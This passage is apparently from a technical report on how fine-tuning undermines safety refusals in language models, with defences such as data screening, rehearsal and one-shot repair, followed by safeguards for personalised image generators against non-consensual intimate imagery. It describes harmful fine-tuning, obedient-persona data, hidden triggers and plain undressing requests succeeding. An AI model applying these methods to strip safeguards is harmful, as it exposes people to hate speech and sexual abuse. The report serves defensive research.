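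*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates the effect of the training process from that of its content. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on questions from Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions, using the original answers in one version and the model's own answers in another. Training on the original answers made the model much more harmful, whereas training on its own answers changed it little. This fits the formula, since answers to which the model already assigns high probability leave little loss to reduce.

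Demonstrations in a prompt can also make a model more likely to produce prohibited output. Safe demonstrations, which pair a prohibited request with a refusal, are meant to counter this. The defences measured below add such pairs to the training data, so a team that puts them in the prompt instead needs to test that approach separately.

### Damage from harmless data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, first taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse prohibited requests, using 5,000 such requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that only looked prohibited. They then fine-tuned the model on one of three harmless tasks, and again with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three sets of prohibited requests.

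| Task | Harmless data only | One-tenth harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (5,000 examples) | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Python code (10,000 examples) | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (5,000 examples) | 6.2% | 78.3% |

Training on maths data alone weakened the model's safety almost as much as training on maths data with 500 harmful examples. A customer therefore can't judge the risk by checking whether the data looks offensive. But the researchers had trained the model to refuse harmful requests themselves, and those refusals may have been easier to lose than a commercial developer's. In tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had aligned, rose from 1.5% to only 7.6% after five passes through the maths dataset GSM8K.

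These datasets contain thousands of examples, but a hundred can be enough to make a model less safe. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned their own version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which then gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of prohibited requests. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples that closely resembled one another raised this to 69.7%, while fine-tuning it instead on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 64.0%. A team with a small dataset should probably vary the format and subject of its examples as much as the task allows.

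Hsiung and colleagues mainly tested whether refusals fade faster when the new task resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal vectors. For each task, they then aligned one model on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it and another on the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model aligned on similar examples gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of prohibited requests, compared with 39.7% for the other model. For dialogue summarisation, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. A model with 13 billion parameters showed a larger gap on the same task, 80.3% against 70.0%.

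One exception to the pattern was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly harmful examples, where the less similar safety data did slightly worse, at 69.7% against 67.0% for the more similar data. Using all roughly 7,700 safety examples worked better than either selection on both harmless tasks, so the amount of alignment data seems to matter more than its similarity to the task. Few customers could act on the finding, because developers rarely publish their alignment data, but a company that hosts several models could use the finding to choose which one to fine-tune for a given customer.

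### Why one safety score isn't enough

A five-point gap between two models may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in training. They tested every version on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 prohibited requests. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If a team tests two defences only once each, it could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

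The same model can also respond differently to the same request. One fine-tuned Llama rebuked a user who asked for an attack on Asian students, then produced xenophobic remarks when asked again. Scores from repeated tests varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

For hate speech, Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the answers were, using Google's Perspective filter. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity. The average stayed around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some answers scored about 0.9. Llama fulfilled more requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. Because a model that stops refusing may produce anything from a mild remark to a serious threat, a team should score the answers as well as count the refusals. Perspective can't do this for sexual content in general, since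 an explicit passage need not be rude or aggressive.

SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each of its 44 categories, too few for a reliable score on any one of them. Reliable separate scores for hate speech and sexual content require more requests of both kinds.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness score fell. They think OpenAI added safeguards during training or when the model answered, but outsiders can't tell which. A hosted model may therefore stay safe where an open one would not, even if its weights are no more resistant.

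### Screening the training data

The most obvious defence is to delete whatever a content filter flags in the dataset. But the filter rates an example by its content, which may not reflect how training on it affects the model.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate the effect of training directly. They start with a prohibited request and a measure of how strongly the model leans towards refusing it:

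S = z(refuse) − z(comply)

The two terms are the model's raw scores for a word that typically opens a refusal and a word that typically opens a compliant answer. Each training example then gets a harmfulness score:

H = g · s

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that example, after any adjustment by the training algorithm, and s is the gradient of S. Training moves the weights against g, so a positive H means learning from the example should make refusals less likely.

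Suppose a model had only two weights and s were (3, 1). An example with g = (2, −1) scores 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, so training on it would weaken refusals. An example with g = (−1, 2) scores −1, so training on it would strengthen them slightly. Scores based on ten different prohibited requests agreed closely, so one request is enough to compute them.

GradShield sets its threshold from the scores. If the scores form a single cluster, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. If they form two clusters, it sets the threshold between them. It can repeat this process until the fine-tuned model passes a safety test and a test on the new task.

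Hu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples of one of three kinds: openly harmful answers, examples from a dataset that includes toxic language, or examples that contained nothing prohibited but taught the model a persona that obeys without question. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with each defence.

| Defence | Openly harmful answers | Dataset with toxic language | Obedient persona |
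|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Added refusals (SafeInstr) | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard caught most of the openly harmful answers but missed much of the persona data, which contains little for a content filter to recognise. SafeInstr, a method that adds examples of refusals to the training set, beat GradShield on the dataset with toxic language. The test requests measure whether the model still refuses, so they don't show whether it has started using toxic language in ordinary conversations. A service operator worried about hate speech would have to check that separately.

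GradShield reduced task performance only slightly. The summaries scored the same with and without it, and the largest loss on four other tasks was three percentage points, on a set of easy science questions. Hu, Huang and colleagues put the extra computation at 25% for a typical run of four passes, because scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass. That figure leaves out retraining. Their procedure first fine-tunes on all the examples and scores them only if the resulting model fails the safety test, so a contaminated dataset takes roughly nine passes instead of four. With a clean dataset, the only extra computation is the safety test.

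Screening also needs a starting model that still refuses harmful requests, because the scores become unreliable once it stops refusing. When 90% of the data was harmful, the attack success rate was still 25% after two rounds. Hu, Huang and colleagues excluded attacks that hide harmful behaviour behind a secret trigger or a code. Such attacks can pass the safety test that the procedure depends on.

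### Constraining the update

Instead of removing examples, a team can restrict how they change the weights. One method, A-GEM, compares the task gradient g with the gradient r of the loss on some stored refusals. If g · r is negative, a step that helps the task would make refusals worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g · r ÷ ‖r‖²) r

With g = (1, −3) and r = (1, 1), the dot product is −2 and ‖r‖² is 2, so g′ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2). The dot product of g′ and r is zero, so a small step along g′ leaves the loss on the stored refusals almost unchanged while still helping the task.

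A-GEM worked well on harmless data. Alssum and colleagues report an ASR of at most 1.6% on their three tasks, and accuracy on maths fell only from 24.8% to 22.6%. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the ASR rose to between 7% and 17%. The harmful examples trained the model to do the opposite of the stored refusals, and A-GEM's correction was too weak to resolve the conflict.

Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for refusing. It left the ASR on maths at 44.8% and cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. The penalty apparently limited changes to weights that coding needed, but let other weights change enough to weaken refusals.

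Zhang, Ma and colleagues remove conflicts along the few directions that carry most of the refusal signal, which they estimate from a single safety example. They report that this recovers nearly all of the original safety in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models without hurting the new task. Their tests of earlier defences show that protection after a few training passes may not last. DeepAlign, which focuses on the opening words of an answer, held the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 4.6% after five passes through 100 harmful examples, but the rate rose to 26.4% after twenty. Without a defence, it was above 95% at both points.

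### Continual learning

The field of continual learning studies how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Several of its methods rehearse the old task during the new training. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some prohibited requests together with the raw scores z that the aligned model produced when it refused them. During fine-tuning, it adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(new task) + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

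f(x) is the current model's raw scores for a stored request x, and λ sets the weight of the rehearsal. The stored scores cover every word the model could have produced, so they preserve more of its behaviour than the refusal text alone.

Alssum and colleagues compared DER with two alternatives. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples every few steps. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal vectors for the new data close to those of the aligned model, and stores no safety examples. The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on maths. In the last two columns, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

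| Method | ASR, harmless data | ASR, 10% harmful | ASR, 30% harmful | Maths accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

Dark Experience Replay (DER) was the most reliable method as the share of harmful data grew. It used 250 stored examples for 5,000 maths problems. With 50 stored examples instead, its attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. On Mistral-7B, DER cut the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1% and lowered accuracy from 49.8% to 48.2%.

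DER's drawback is over-blocking. It refused about one in seven of the requests in the last column, which look harmful but aren't. For hate speech and sexual content, these requests include help with counter-speech and questions about sexual health, so a low ASR alone doesn't make DER a good choice. Some of the over-blocking may come from the model's original alignment, and ordinary fine-tuning removed it along with the useful refusals. LwF refused far fewer harmless requests, but its protection collapsed when harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, so it would suit a team that trusts its dataset.

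Adding refusals to the training set, as SafeInstr does, produced conflicting results. Alssum and colleagues got an ASR of 5.8% on maths with a tenth of the data harmful. In the GradShield tests, SafeInstr left the ASR at 93% on openly harmful answers, despite using one refusal per harmful example, twice the ratio Alssum and colleagues used. The GradShield tests also used different harmful examples and twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A defence that works at a low learning rate may fail at a higher one, so a team should test it with the settings it plans to use.

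### Repair with a single example

A team can try to repair a model whose safety is already damaged. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tune such a model for ten passes on one general request for something harmful, paired with a short refusal. They claim this fully restores safety with almost no compute. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the damage came from 100 harmful examples.

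| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Llama and GPT-4.1 fully recovered their original refusal rates, though GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer. Qwen and Mistral ended slightly below theirs, and the repaired Mistral still answered about one prohibited request in six. The method restores roughly the refusals a model used to have, so it can't make up for weak alignment.

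The repair works because different refusals change the weights in similar directions. When Zhang, He and colleagues compared the main directions in the gradient of one general refusal with those for a set of refusals, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. The repair also worked when the damage came from an obedient persona, 1,000 harmful examples or a hidden trigger, although Mistral's rate stayed between 15% and 18% in these cases.

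General refusals repaired Llama 2 7B better than the refusals tested on specific topics. A refusal to write hate speech or incite violence left an overall attack success rate of 12.4%, and a refusal to write explicit sexual content left 8.2%. Three general refusals left between 0.0% and 0.3%. These results suggest that a team worried about hate speech should still repair the model with a general refusal. However, the rates cover prohibited requests of every kind, so they don't show that the hate-speech example failed to restore refusals of hate speech.

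The test shows that the repair worked against both hate speech and sexual content in Llama-3.1, but it can't establish this for either kind of harm in Mistral. It had 330 requests in 11 categories, including hate and adult content. Llama-3.1's overall ASR was zero, so its ASR was zero in every category. Mistral's was 16.4%, or 54 requests. Each category had about 30 requests, so Mistral could have answered every request for adult content.

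Scores on the customer's task changed by at most 0.3 points, and repairing Llama 2 took one to two minutes of computing time. More safety examples added little safety and lowered task performance. Scores on maths, database queries or summarising wouldn't reveal over-blocking, though, because none of those tasks involves sensitive subjects. Llama-3.1's drop from an original 1.5% to 0.0% is a reason to check whether it now also refuses harmless requests. In a related experiment, Zhang, He and colleagues pushed a model's weights too far in the refusal direction, and it began to reject ordinary requests.

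### An order of work

The steps below suit a team that has a few dozen to a few thousand examples and controls the training.

1. *Baseline test.* Before training, the team tests the model on prohibited requests, with separate sets for hate speech and each kind of sexual content. It adds allowed requests that resemble them, such as a victim's account of abuse or a question about contraception. It leaves out CSAM for legal reasons. It runs the test several times, at the settings that users will have.
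2. *Data screen.* A content filter removes openly prohibited examples, and people read the rest if there are only a few hundred. They look for examples that teach unconditional obedience. Gradient scores are worth computing if the data comes from outside customers or if a trial run fails the safety test.
3. *Training.* The team uses as few passes as the task needs and saves the model after each one. It can rehearse refusals with DER, starting with stored examples equal to about 5% of the dataset. Including allowed requests with helpful answers may limit the over-blocking.
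4. *Repeat test.* The team runs the baseline test on each saved version, and on a second or third training run if it can afford them. If refusals have weakened, it can try a repair with one general refusal and test again. A version that refuses more prohibited requests but also many more allowed ones has not passed.
5. *External filter.* The team puts a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs, even if the repeat test went well.

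An external filter helps because fine-tuning the language model doesn't change the filter's weights. Suppose users send 1,000 prohibited requests, the model originally answers 2% of them, and an output filter catches 90% of the prohibited answers. The filter stops 18 answers, and two reach users. If fine-tuning raises the model's answer rate to 66%, the filter stops 594 of the 660 prohibited answers, and 66 reach users. A filter that was good enough for the original model may therefore be inadequate for the fine-tuned one, and the team may have to lower the filter's threshold or restore the model's refusals.

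This calculation assumes that the filter is as accurate on the new model's answers as on the old one's. This assumption may fail if the new model writes in an unfamiliar style or uses coded expressions. It is also less certain for a filter that shares the guarded model's weights, as LoRA-Guard does, because fine-tuning those weights changes the filter's input.

A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the filter in place, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. They can also skip the data screen and undo a repair by training the model again. Stronger alignment before release offers limited protection against deliberate retraining. The 7-billion-parameter model that Hsiung and colleagues aligned with their full safety dataset still gave unsafe answers to 64% of prohibited requests after training on 100 harmful examples.

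## Guarding image generators adapted from a few pictures

Most image generators have no refusals that fine-tuning could weaken, so developers have to put safeguards in the training data, in the weights or around the model. Adapting a generator with a few pictures also creates a risk that its developer can't test for in advance, because the output can show a real person whom the user knows but the developer doesn't.

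### From a few photographs to a likeness

Most open image generators are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, c, and the generator starts from random noise, z, which it cleans up over a number of steps. At each step t it estimates the noise ε in the picture twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(z, t) + w × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

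The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and some safeguards work by changing it. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 7.5 as a typical value of w for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator.

Personalisation trains the same estimate on the user's photographs. The software adds known noise n to each photograph and adjusts the weights, or a LoRA adapter, to reduce the error:

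L = average of ‖n − ε(z, c, t)‖²

In DreamBooth, described earlier, c comes from a caption that contains a rare string, so the string comes to represent the person. The generator can still draw beaches, hospital gowns and possibly nudity, and it can combine any of these with the new face.

Photo-editing models need no extra training. They generate a new picture from one photograph and an instruction, keeping the face and pose and changing what the instruction mentions. The photograph works much like a single example in a prompt. Editing takes seconds and requires no skill from the user.

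A generated nude that shows no real person is lawful adult material, which many services allow, but the same image with a colleague's face is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A nudity detector gives both images about the same score, so a safeguard must also consider whom the image shows.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The study used the models' descriptions and download records, so it doesn't show how many downloads led to sexual images.

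### Cleaning the training data

A developer can start by keeping prohibited pictures out of the training data. Developers must exclude CSAM, but they can choose whether to exclude lawful nudity. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1.4 without a nudity filter and version 2.1 on filtered data.

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested versions 1.4 and 2.1 on prompts for sexual images. A detector flagged 72.6% of the pictures from version 1.4 and 48.8% of those from version 2.1. On violent prompts, the share rose from 28.4% to 33.8%. The versions differ in more than their training data, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that filtering out nudity helps with other kinds of harm.

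Cleaning the training data can fail because it relies on a classifier, and every classifier misses something. A generator can also combine things it learned separately, so even a dataset with no CSAM is risky if it contains both adult nudity and ordinary photographs of children. A careful developer leaves one of the two out.

Cleaning the training data has an advantage over safeguards that developers add later. If the generator never learned to draw nudity, a user who personalises it with a few clothed portraits can't restore that ability. But a user whose own pictures contain nudity can still teach the generator to draw it.

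### Checking the prompt and the photograph

The simplest prompt filter looks for prohibited words. A more flexible one turns the prompt p into a vector, compares it with a list of prohibited concepts q, and blocks it if the closest match exceeds a threshold τ:

max cos(p, q) > τ

Suppose the blocking threshold τ is 0.80. A request for a Renaissance Venus might score 0.81 and be blocked, while an abusive request in polite language scores 0.78 and passes. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such errors by comparing the prompt with its nearest neighbours among both harmful and harmless examples. If the harmful ones are closer as a group, their system edits the offending region of the picture instead of blocking the whole image, so the user still gets something usable after a false alarm. For photographs of real people, refusal is safer because a partly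 corrected picture of a colleague may still humiliate her.

SafeGuider checks each prompt using the vector for its end marker, which summarises the whole text. A small network classifies this vector as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, a search changes the prompt's words until the network classifies it as safe, while keeping the meaning as close to the original as it can. Qi and colleagues report that at most 5.48% of hostile prompts succeeded in any of their tests, and that every harmless prompt still produced a picture.

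These filters judge text, and in photo editing the text is only half of the request. Asking for swimwear is ordinary if the upload shows a shop mannequin and abusive if it shows a classmate. An editing service therefore needs to check the two together:

1. Does the upload match known CSAM, or does a dedicated classifier such as OpenAI's flag it?
2. Does it show a real person?
3. Could that person be a minor?
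4. Does the request ask for nudity or a sexual pose, or otherwise sexualise the person?

If the answers to the second and fourth questions are both yes, the service refuses without having to determine consent. If the person could be a minor, it should also escalate the case. The rule also blocks adults who want to edit intimate pictures of themselves, which seems acceptable for a general-purpose service.

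A company that offers personalisation is better placed to run the checks, because it receives the training pictures before the adapted generator exists. It can check those pictures once and, if they show a real person, label the resulting adapter "real person". The strict rule then applies to every prompt that uses the adapter, whatever string stands for the person.

### Suppressing a concept inside the generator

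Developers can also change how the generator responds to a prohibited concept. ESD, a method that many later ones build on, fine-tunes the generator so that its estimate for a concept c moves towards

ε(z, t) − η × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

The estimates in this target come from a frozen copy of the original generator, and η sets how strongly the target is pushed away from the concept. Suppose that for one number in the picture, the frozen copy estimates 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. The edited generator therefore moves away from nudity when given a prompt for it.

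Other methods edit different parts of the model. UCE rewrites the matrices that connect the text to the picture, using a formula instead of a training run. SafeGen alters layers that process only the picture, so suppression depends less on the wording of the request.

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a safety prompt, a vector that the system adds to every user's prompt, without changing the generator's weights. The method resembles the prompt-tuning used for text filters. The researchers collected 789 harmful prompts, generated a picture from each, and made a safe version by editing only the unsafe parts. Training moves the generator's noise estimate towards the safe version and away from the unsafe one. They also trained on 200 harmless prompts so that the vector would leave ordinary pictures unchanged. They trained one vector each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing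 content and joined the four, so a service can add a category without retraining the rest.

PromptSafe does the same job without training pictures. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as safe ones with a similar meaning, which gave 572 pairs after checks. For each pair, training penalises the learned vector by

max(0, ‖ẽ − s‖² − ‖ẽ − u‖² + M)

Here u is the generator's noise estimate for the unsafe prompt, s is its estimate for the safe rewrite, and ẽ is its estimate for the unsafe prompt with the vector added. Suppose the margin M is 1, and ẽ's squared distance is 0.6 from s and 1.2 from u. The penalty is then 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4. It reaches zero once the squared distance to s is at least 1 less than the squared distance to u.

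A fixed safety vector also affects harmless prompts, so PromptSafe multiplies the vector by a score γ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the prompt. The average γ was 0.99 for harmful prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones.

### The PromptSafe comparison

Jing and colleagues compared PromptSafe with other defences, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The harmful prompts came from I2P, a public collection, and the harmless ones from COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The table gives the share of pictures flagged by the detector from *Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 study. The match score measures how well pictures fit harmless prompts, and higher is better.

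| Defence | Sexual prompts | Average, four categories | Match score, harmless prompts | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64% | 38.19% | 26.56 | 0.58 |
| Cleaned data (version 2.1) | 48.76% | 34.33% | 26.07 | 1.29 |
| SafeGen | 2.49% | 13.44% | 24.64 | 3.27 |
| UCE | 13.93% | 11.07% | 25.23 | 0.93 |
| SafeGuider | 11.44% | 8.33% | 26.27 | 6.25 |
| PromptGuard | 1.99% | 6.22% | 25.75 | 0.59 |
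| PromptSafe | 1.99% | 2.36% | 26.30 | 0.58 |

PromptSafe has the lowest average, but its lead over PromptGuard comes entirely from violent, political and disturbing pictures. The two tie on sexual prompts at 1.99%, and SafeGen is close behind at 2.49%. These percentages fit a test of about 200 pictures per category, in which they would be four pictures and five. The table therefore shows no clear safety advantage among the three for a service that only needs to block nudity, although SafeGen is slower and harms ordinary pictures more.

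The researchers were testing their own method, and parts of the set-up favoured it. They selected PromptSafe's training pairs with a checker based on the same *Unsafe Diffusion* work as the one used to evaluate it. They also trained the network that produces γ on captions from COCO, the source of the harmless test. On two other sets of harmless prompts, the match score was 0.44 and 0.65 lower than the unprotected generator's, compared with 0.26 lower in the main test. These drops are still smaller than PromptGuard's.

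COCO captions describe things like cranes and tennis rackets, so the match score doesn't measure whether PromptSafe spoils a breast-screening diagram or a life drawing. The evidence on hate is thin. Across five categories that PromptSafe was not trained on, including hate and harassment, the share of unsafe images fell from 14.5% to 2.0%, but there is no separate figure for hate. None of these tests used a personalised generator or an uploaded photograph, and Jing and colleagues leave editing existing pictures to future work.

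### Whether suppressed concepts return

Suppressing sexual content can leave much of the generator's knowledge of it in place. ESD changes what the generator does when a prompt asks for nudity, and a safety prompt changes none of its weights. Later training can weaken a change like ESD's, even if the new pictures contain nothing sexual, because the loss measures only the new task, which here is reproducing the user's photographs. Training on harmless maths problems can weaken a language model's refusals for the same reason.

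The closest measurements concern a different kind of further training, which makes generators faster by teaching a new version to imitate a slower original in one to four drawing steps instead of dozens. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used ESD to suppress nudity in both original and fast versions, then gave them 1,000 sexual prompts. They checked the pictures with NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and the safety checker that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion.

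| Generator | NudeNet, before ESD | NudeNet, after | Safety checker, before | Safety checker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 24% | 8% | 54% | 39% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (fast) | 32% | 15% | 66% | 57% |
| FLUX Dev | 26% | 6% | 61% | 33% |
| FLUX SCFM (fast) | 33% | 8% | 71% | 46% |

Suppression left more nudity in the fast versions. Ziv and Sharif also used another erasure method to suppress nudity in FLUX Dev, then trained a fast version from the result. That version was less safe than the suppressed FLUX Dev, so the extra training removed some of the protection.

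Ziv and Sharif looked for a direct conflict between training for speed and training for suppression and found almost none, since their gradients were nearly unrelated. But some fast versions were fragile. The same small change in the weights disturbed SD3.5 Turbo's estimates about twice as much as those of the original model. A personalised adapter is also a small change in the weights, so fast generators may lose their suppression more easily when users adapt them. That is a guess, because Ziv and Sharif didn't test personalisation, which trains on far fewer pictures and for much less time.

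Defences exist for parts of the problem. Ziv and Sharif's method, DICE, tailors its suppression of unsafe content to how the fast version was trained. On FLUX Schnell, another fast generator, it left 4.6% of pictures unsafe, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods they tested. To defend against users who hold the weights, Yuan and colleagues point to Patronus, which combines moderation inside the generator with training that makes the generator harder to alter.

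A company that personalises generators for customers can use the routine recommended for language models. It adapts a generator with nudity suppressed to something harmless, such as a mug, and repeats the baseline test on lawful adult prompts. If more nudity appears, it can reapply the suppression after each adaptation or include it in the adaptation training. It can't run this test for CSAM, so there it has to rely on the checks around the generator.

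### Checking the finished picture

Stable Diffusion's safety checker converts the finished picture into a CLIP vector and measures its similarity to a fixed list of unsafe concepts. If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker flags the picture and the software returns a black image instead. NudeNet draws a box around each body part it recognises and gives each box a confidence score. Ziv and Sharif counted a picture as unsafe if the confidence for any explicit part was at least 0.2.

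The two checkers can give very different totals. After ESD, NudeNet flagged 6% of FLUX Dev's pictures and the safety checker flagged 33%. Both flagged fewer pictures from the same generators, so either can be used to compare two defences. Neither figure reliably estimates how much nudity reaches users. Before choosing a checker or a threshold, a team has to compare the checkers' results on a sample of pictures with its own labels.

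The rate per picture also understates how likely a determined user is to get a prohibited picture. With ESD, SD3.5 Large produced nudity in 8% of pictures, but for 26.5% of prompts at least one of five attempts did. If the attempts were independent, that share would have been about 35%, so the failures are concentrated in certain prompts. An operator should count blocked attempts per account and stop an account that keeps trying.

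For photo editing, the checker should compare the result with the upload. If the upload shows a clothed person and the same person wears less in the result, the edit has undressed them, even if the remaining clothing would pass as beachwear. A detector that looks only for exposed body parts misses this kind of abuse, which became very common early in 2026.

### Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or worse. Reader Supported News' *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* cites one researcher's estimate of over 7,700 sexualised images an hour. On 5 January, the British regulator Ofcom said it had urgently contacted X and xAI about images that undressed people or sexualised children, Dazed reported.

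xAI then restricted the feature, but at first the restriction had gaps. According to Reader Supported News, people could still make bikini pictures and far more graphic ones in Grok's private chat on X and in its separate app. A safeguard that belongs to one interface protects only that interface, so the checks should sit with the generator, where every request has to pass through them.

Human review could not have filled the gap. At 7,700 an hour, the generator would produce about 185,000 sexualised pictures a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so xAI would have needed nearly 400 reviewers a day for these pictures alone. However, xAI ran the generator itself, so it could have checked every upload, request and result automatically.

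### Nine editing models on Hugging Face

Responsibility is harder to assign on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish models and run them in web applications called Spaces. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined whether these rules were enforced.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests. In one, from June 2026, they collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked prompts or uploads. Senator Hassan's letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the U.S. Congress, puts the number of audited Spaces at nearly 500, so about 15 had a check. The audit could have missed safeguards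 outside a Space's own code.

The second test checked whether the models themselves would refuse. The group took the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied. One picture and one request are too few to estimate any model's failure rate, but the test shows that a user needed no tricks to get such an image from those seven.

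For the third test, AI Forensics published its own editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another model classified the submissions, and people checked a sample. The model labelled 73% of them, about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

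Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual editing, but repeated attempts could have inflated it. Someone who wants a background removed may leave after one error, while someone with a sexual request may try several wordings, each counted as a new submission. The researchers recorded no accounts, so they can't say how many people made the requests, and they couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The share also describes free, unmoderated tools, which probably attract people whom other services have turned away. Even so, the pages received hundreds of sexual requests in one week without being promoted for that purpose, which is enough to show that the missing safeguards matter.

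Hugging Face had not answered WIRED's questions about moderation when WIRED first published its story on the findings. Some pages that promoted undressing services disappeared after WIRED got in touch, but WIRED could not establish whether its questions were the reason. AI Forensics had sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service for reporting online content.

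### Who can enforce what

The developer chooses the training data and can suppress concepts before release. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can also correct mistakes later, while one that publishes them can release a safer version but can't recall the old one.

A hosting platform can filter whatever runs on its own computers. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to screen prompts and scan outputs for all Spaces instead of leaving this to each Space's author. Platforms can also look for dangerous applications before anybody complains. In an August update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and said it had found such Spaces on Hugging Face.

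Downloadable models are harder to guard, because the platform never sees what users make with them. It can remove a model whose name or sample pictures identify a real person. For models whose purpose is disguised, *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the weights and internal vectors for signs of training on prohibited images. Nobody has yet tested this method in controlled experiments. If it works, a model could be checked without generating CSAM, which is illegal even for testing.

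Models removed from one platform also reappear on others. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that users had re-uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They were still there more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Platforms could share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, which would stop exact copies but not retrained versions.

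The operator of an application is in the strongest position to prevent misuse because it receives the photograph, the request and the result, and knows which account made the request. It can apply every check described above even if the underlying generator has no safeguards. A general-purpose service without reasonable safeguards may violate the European Union's ban.

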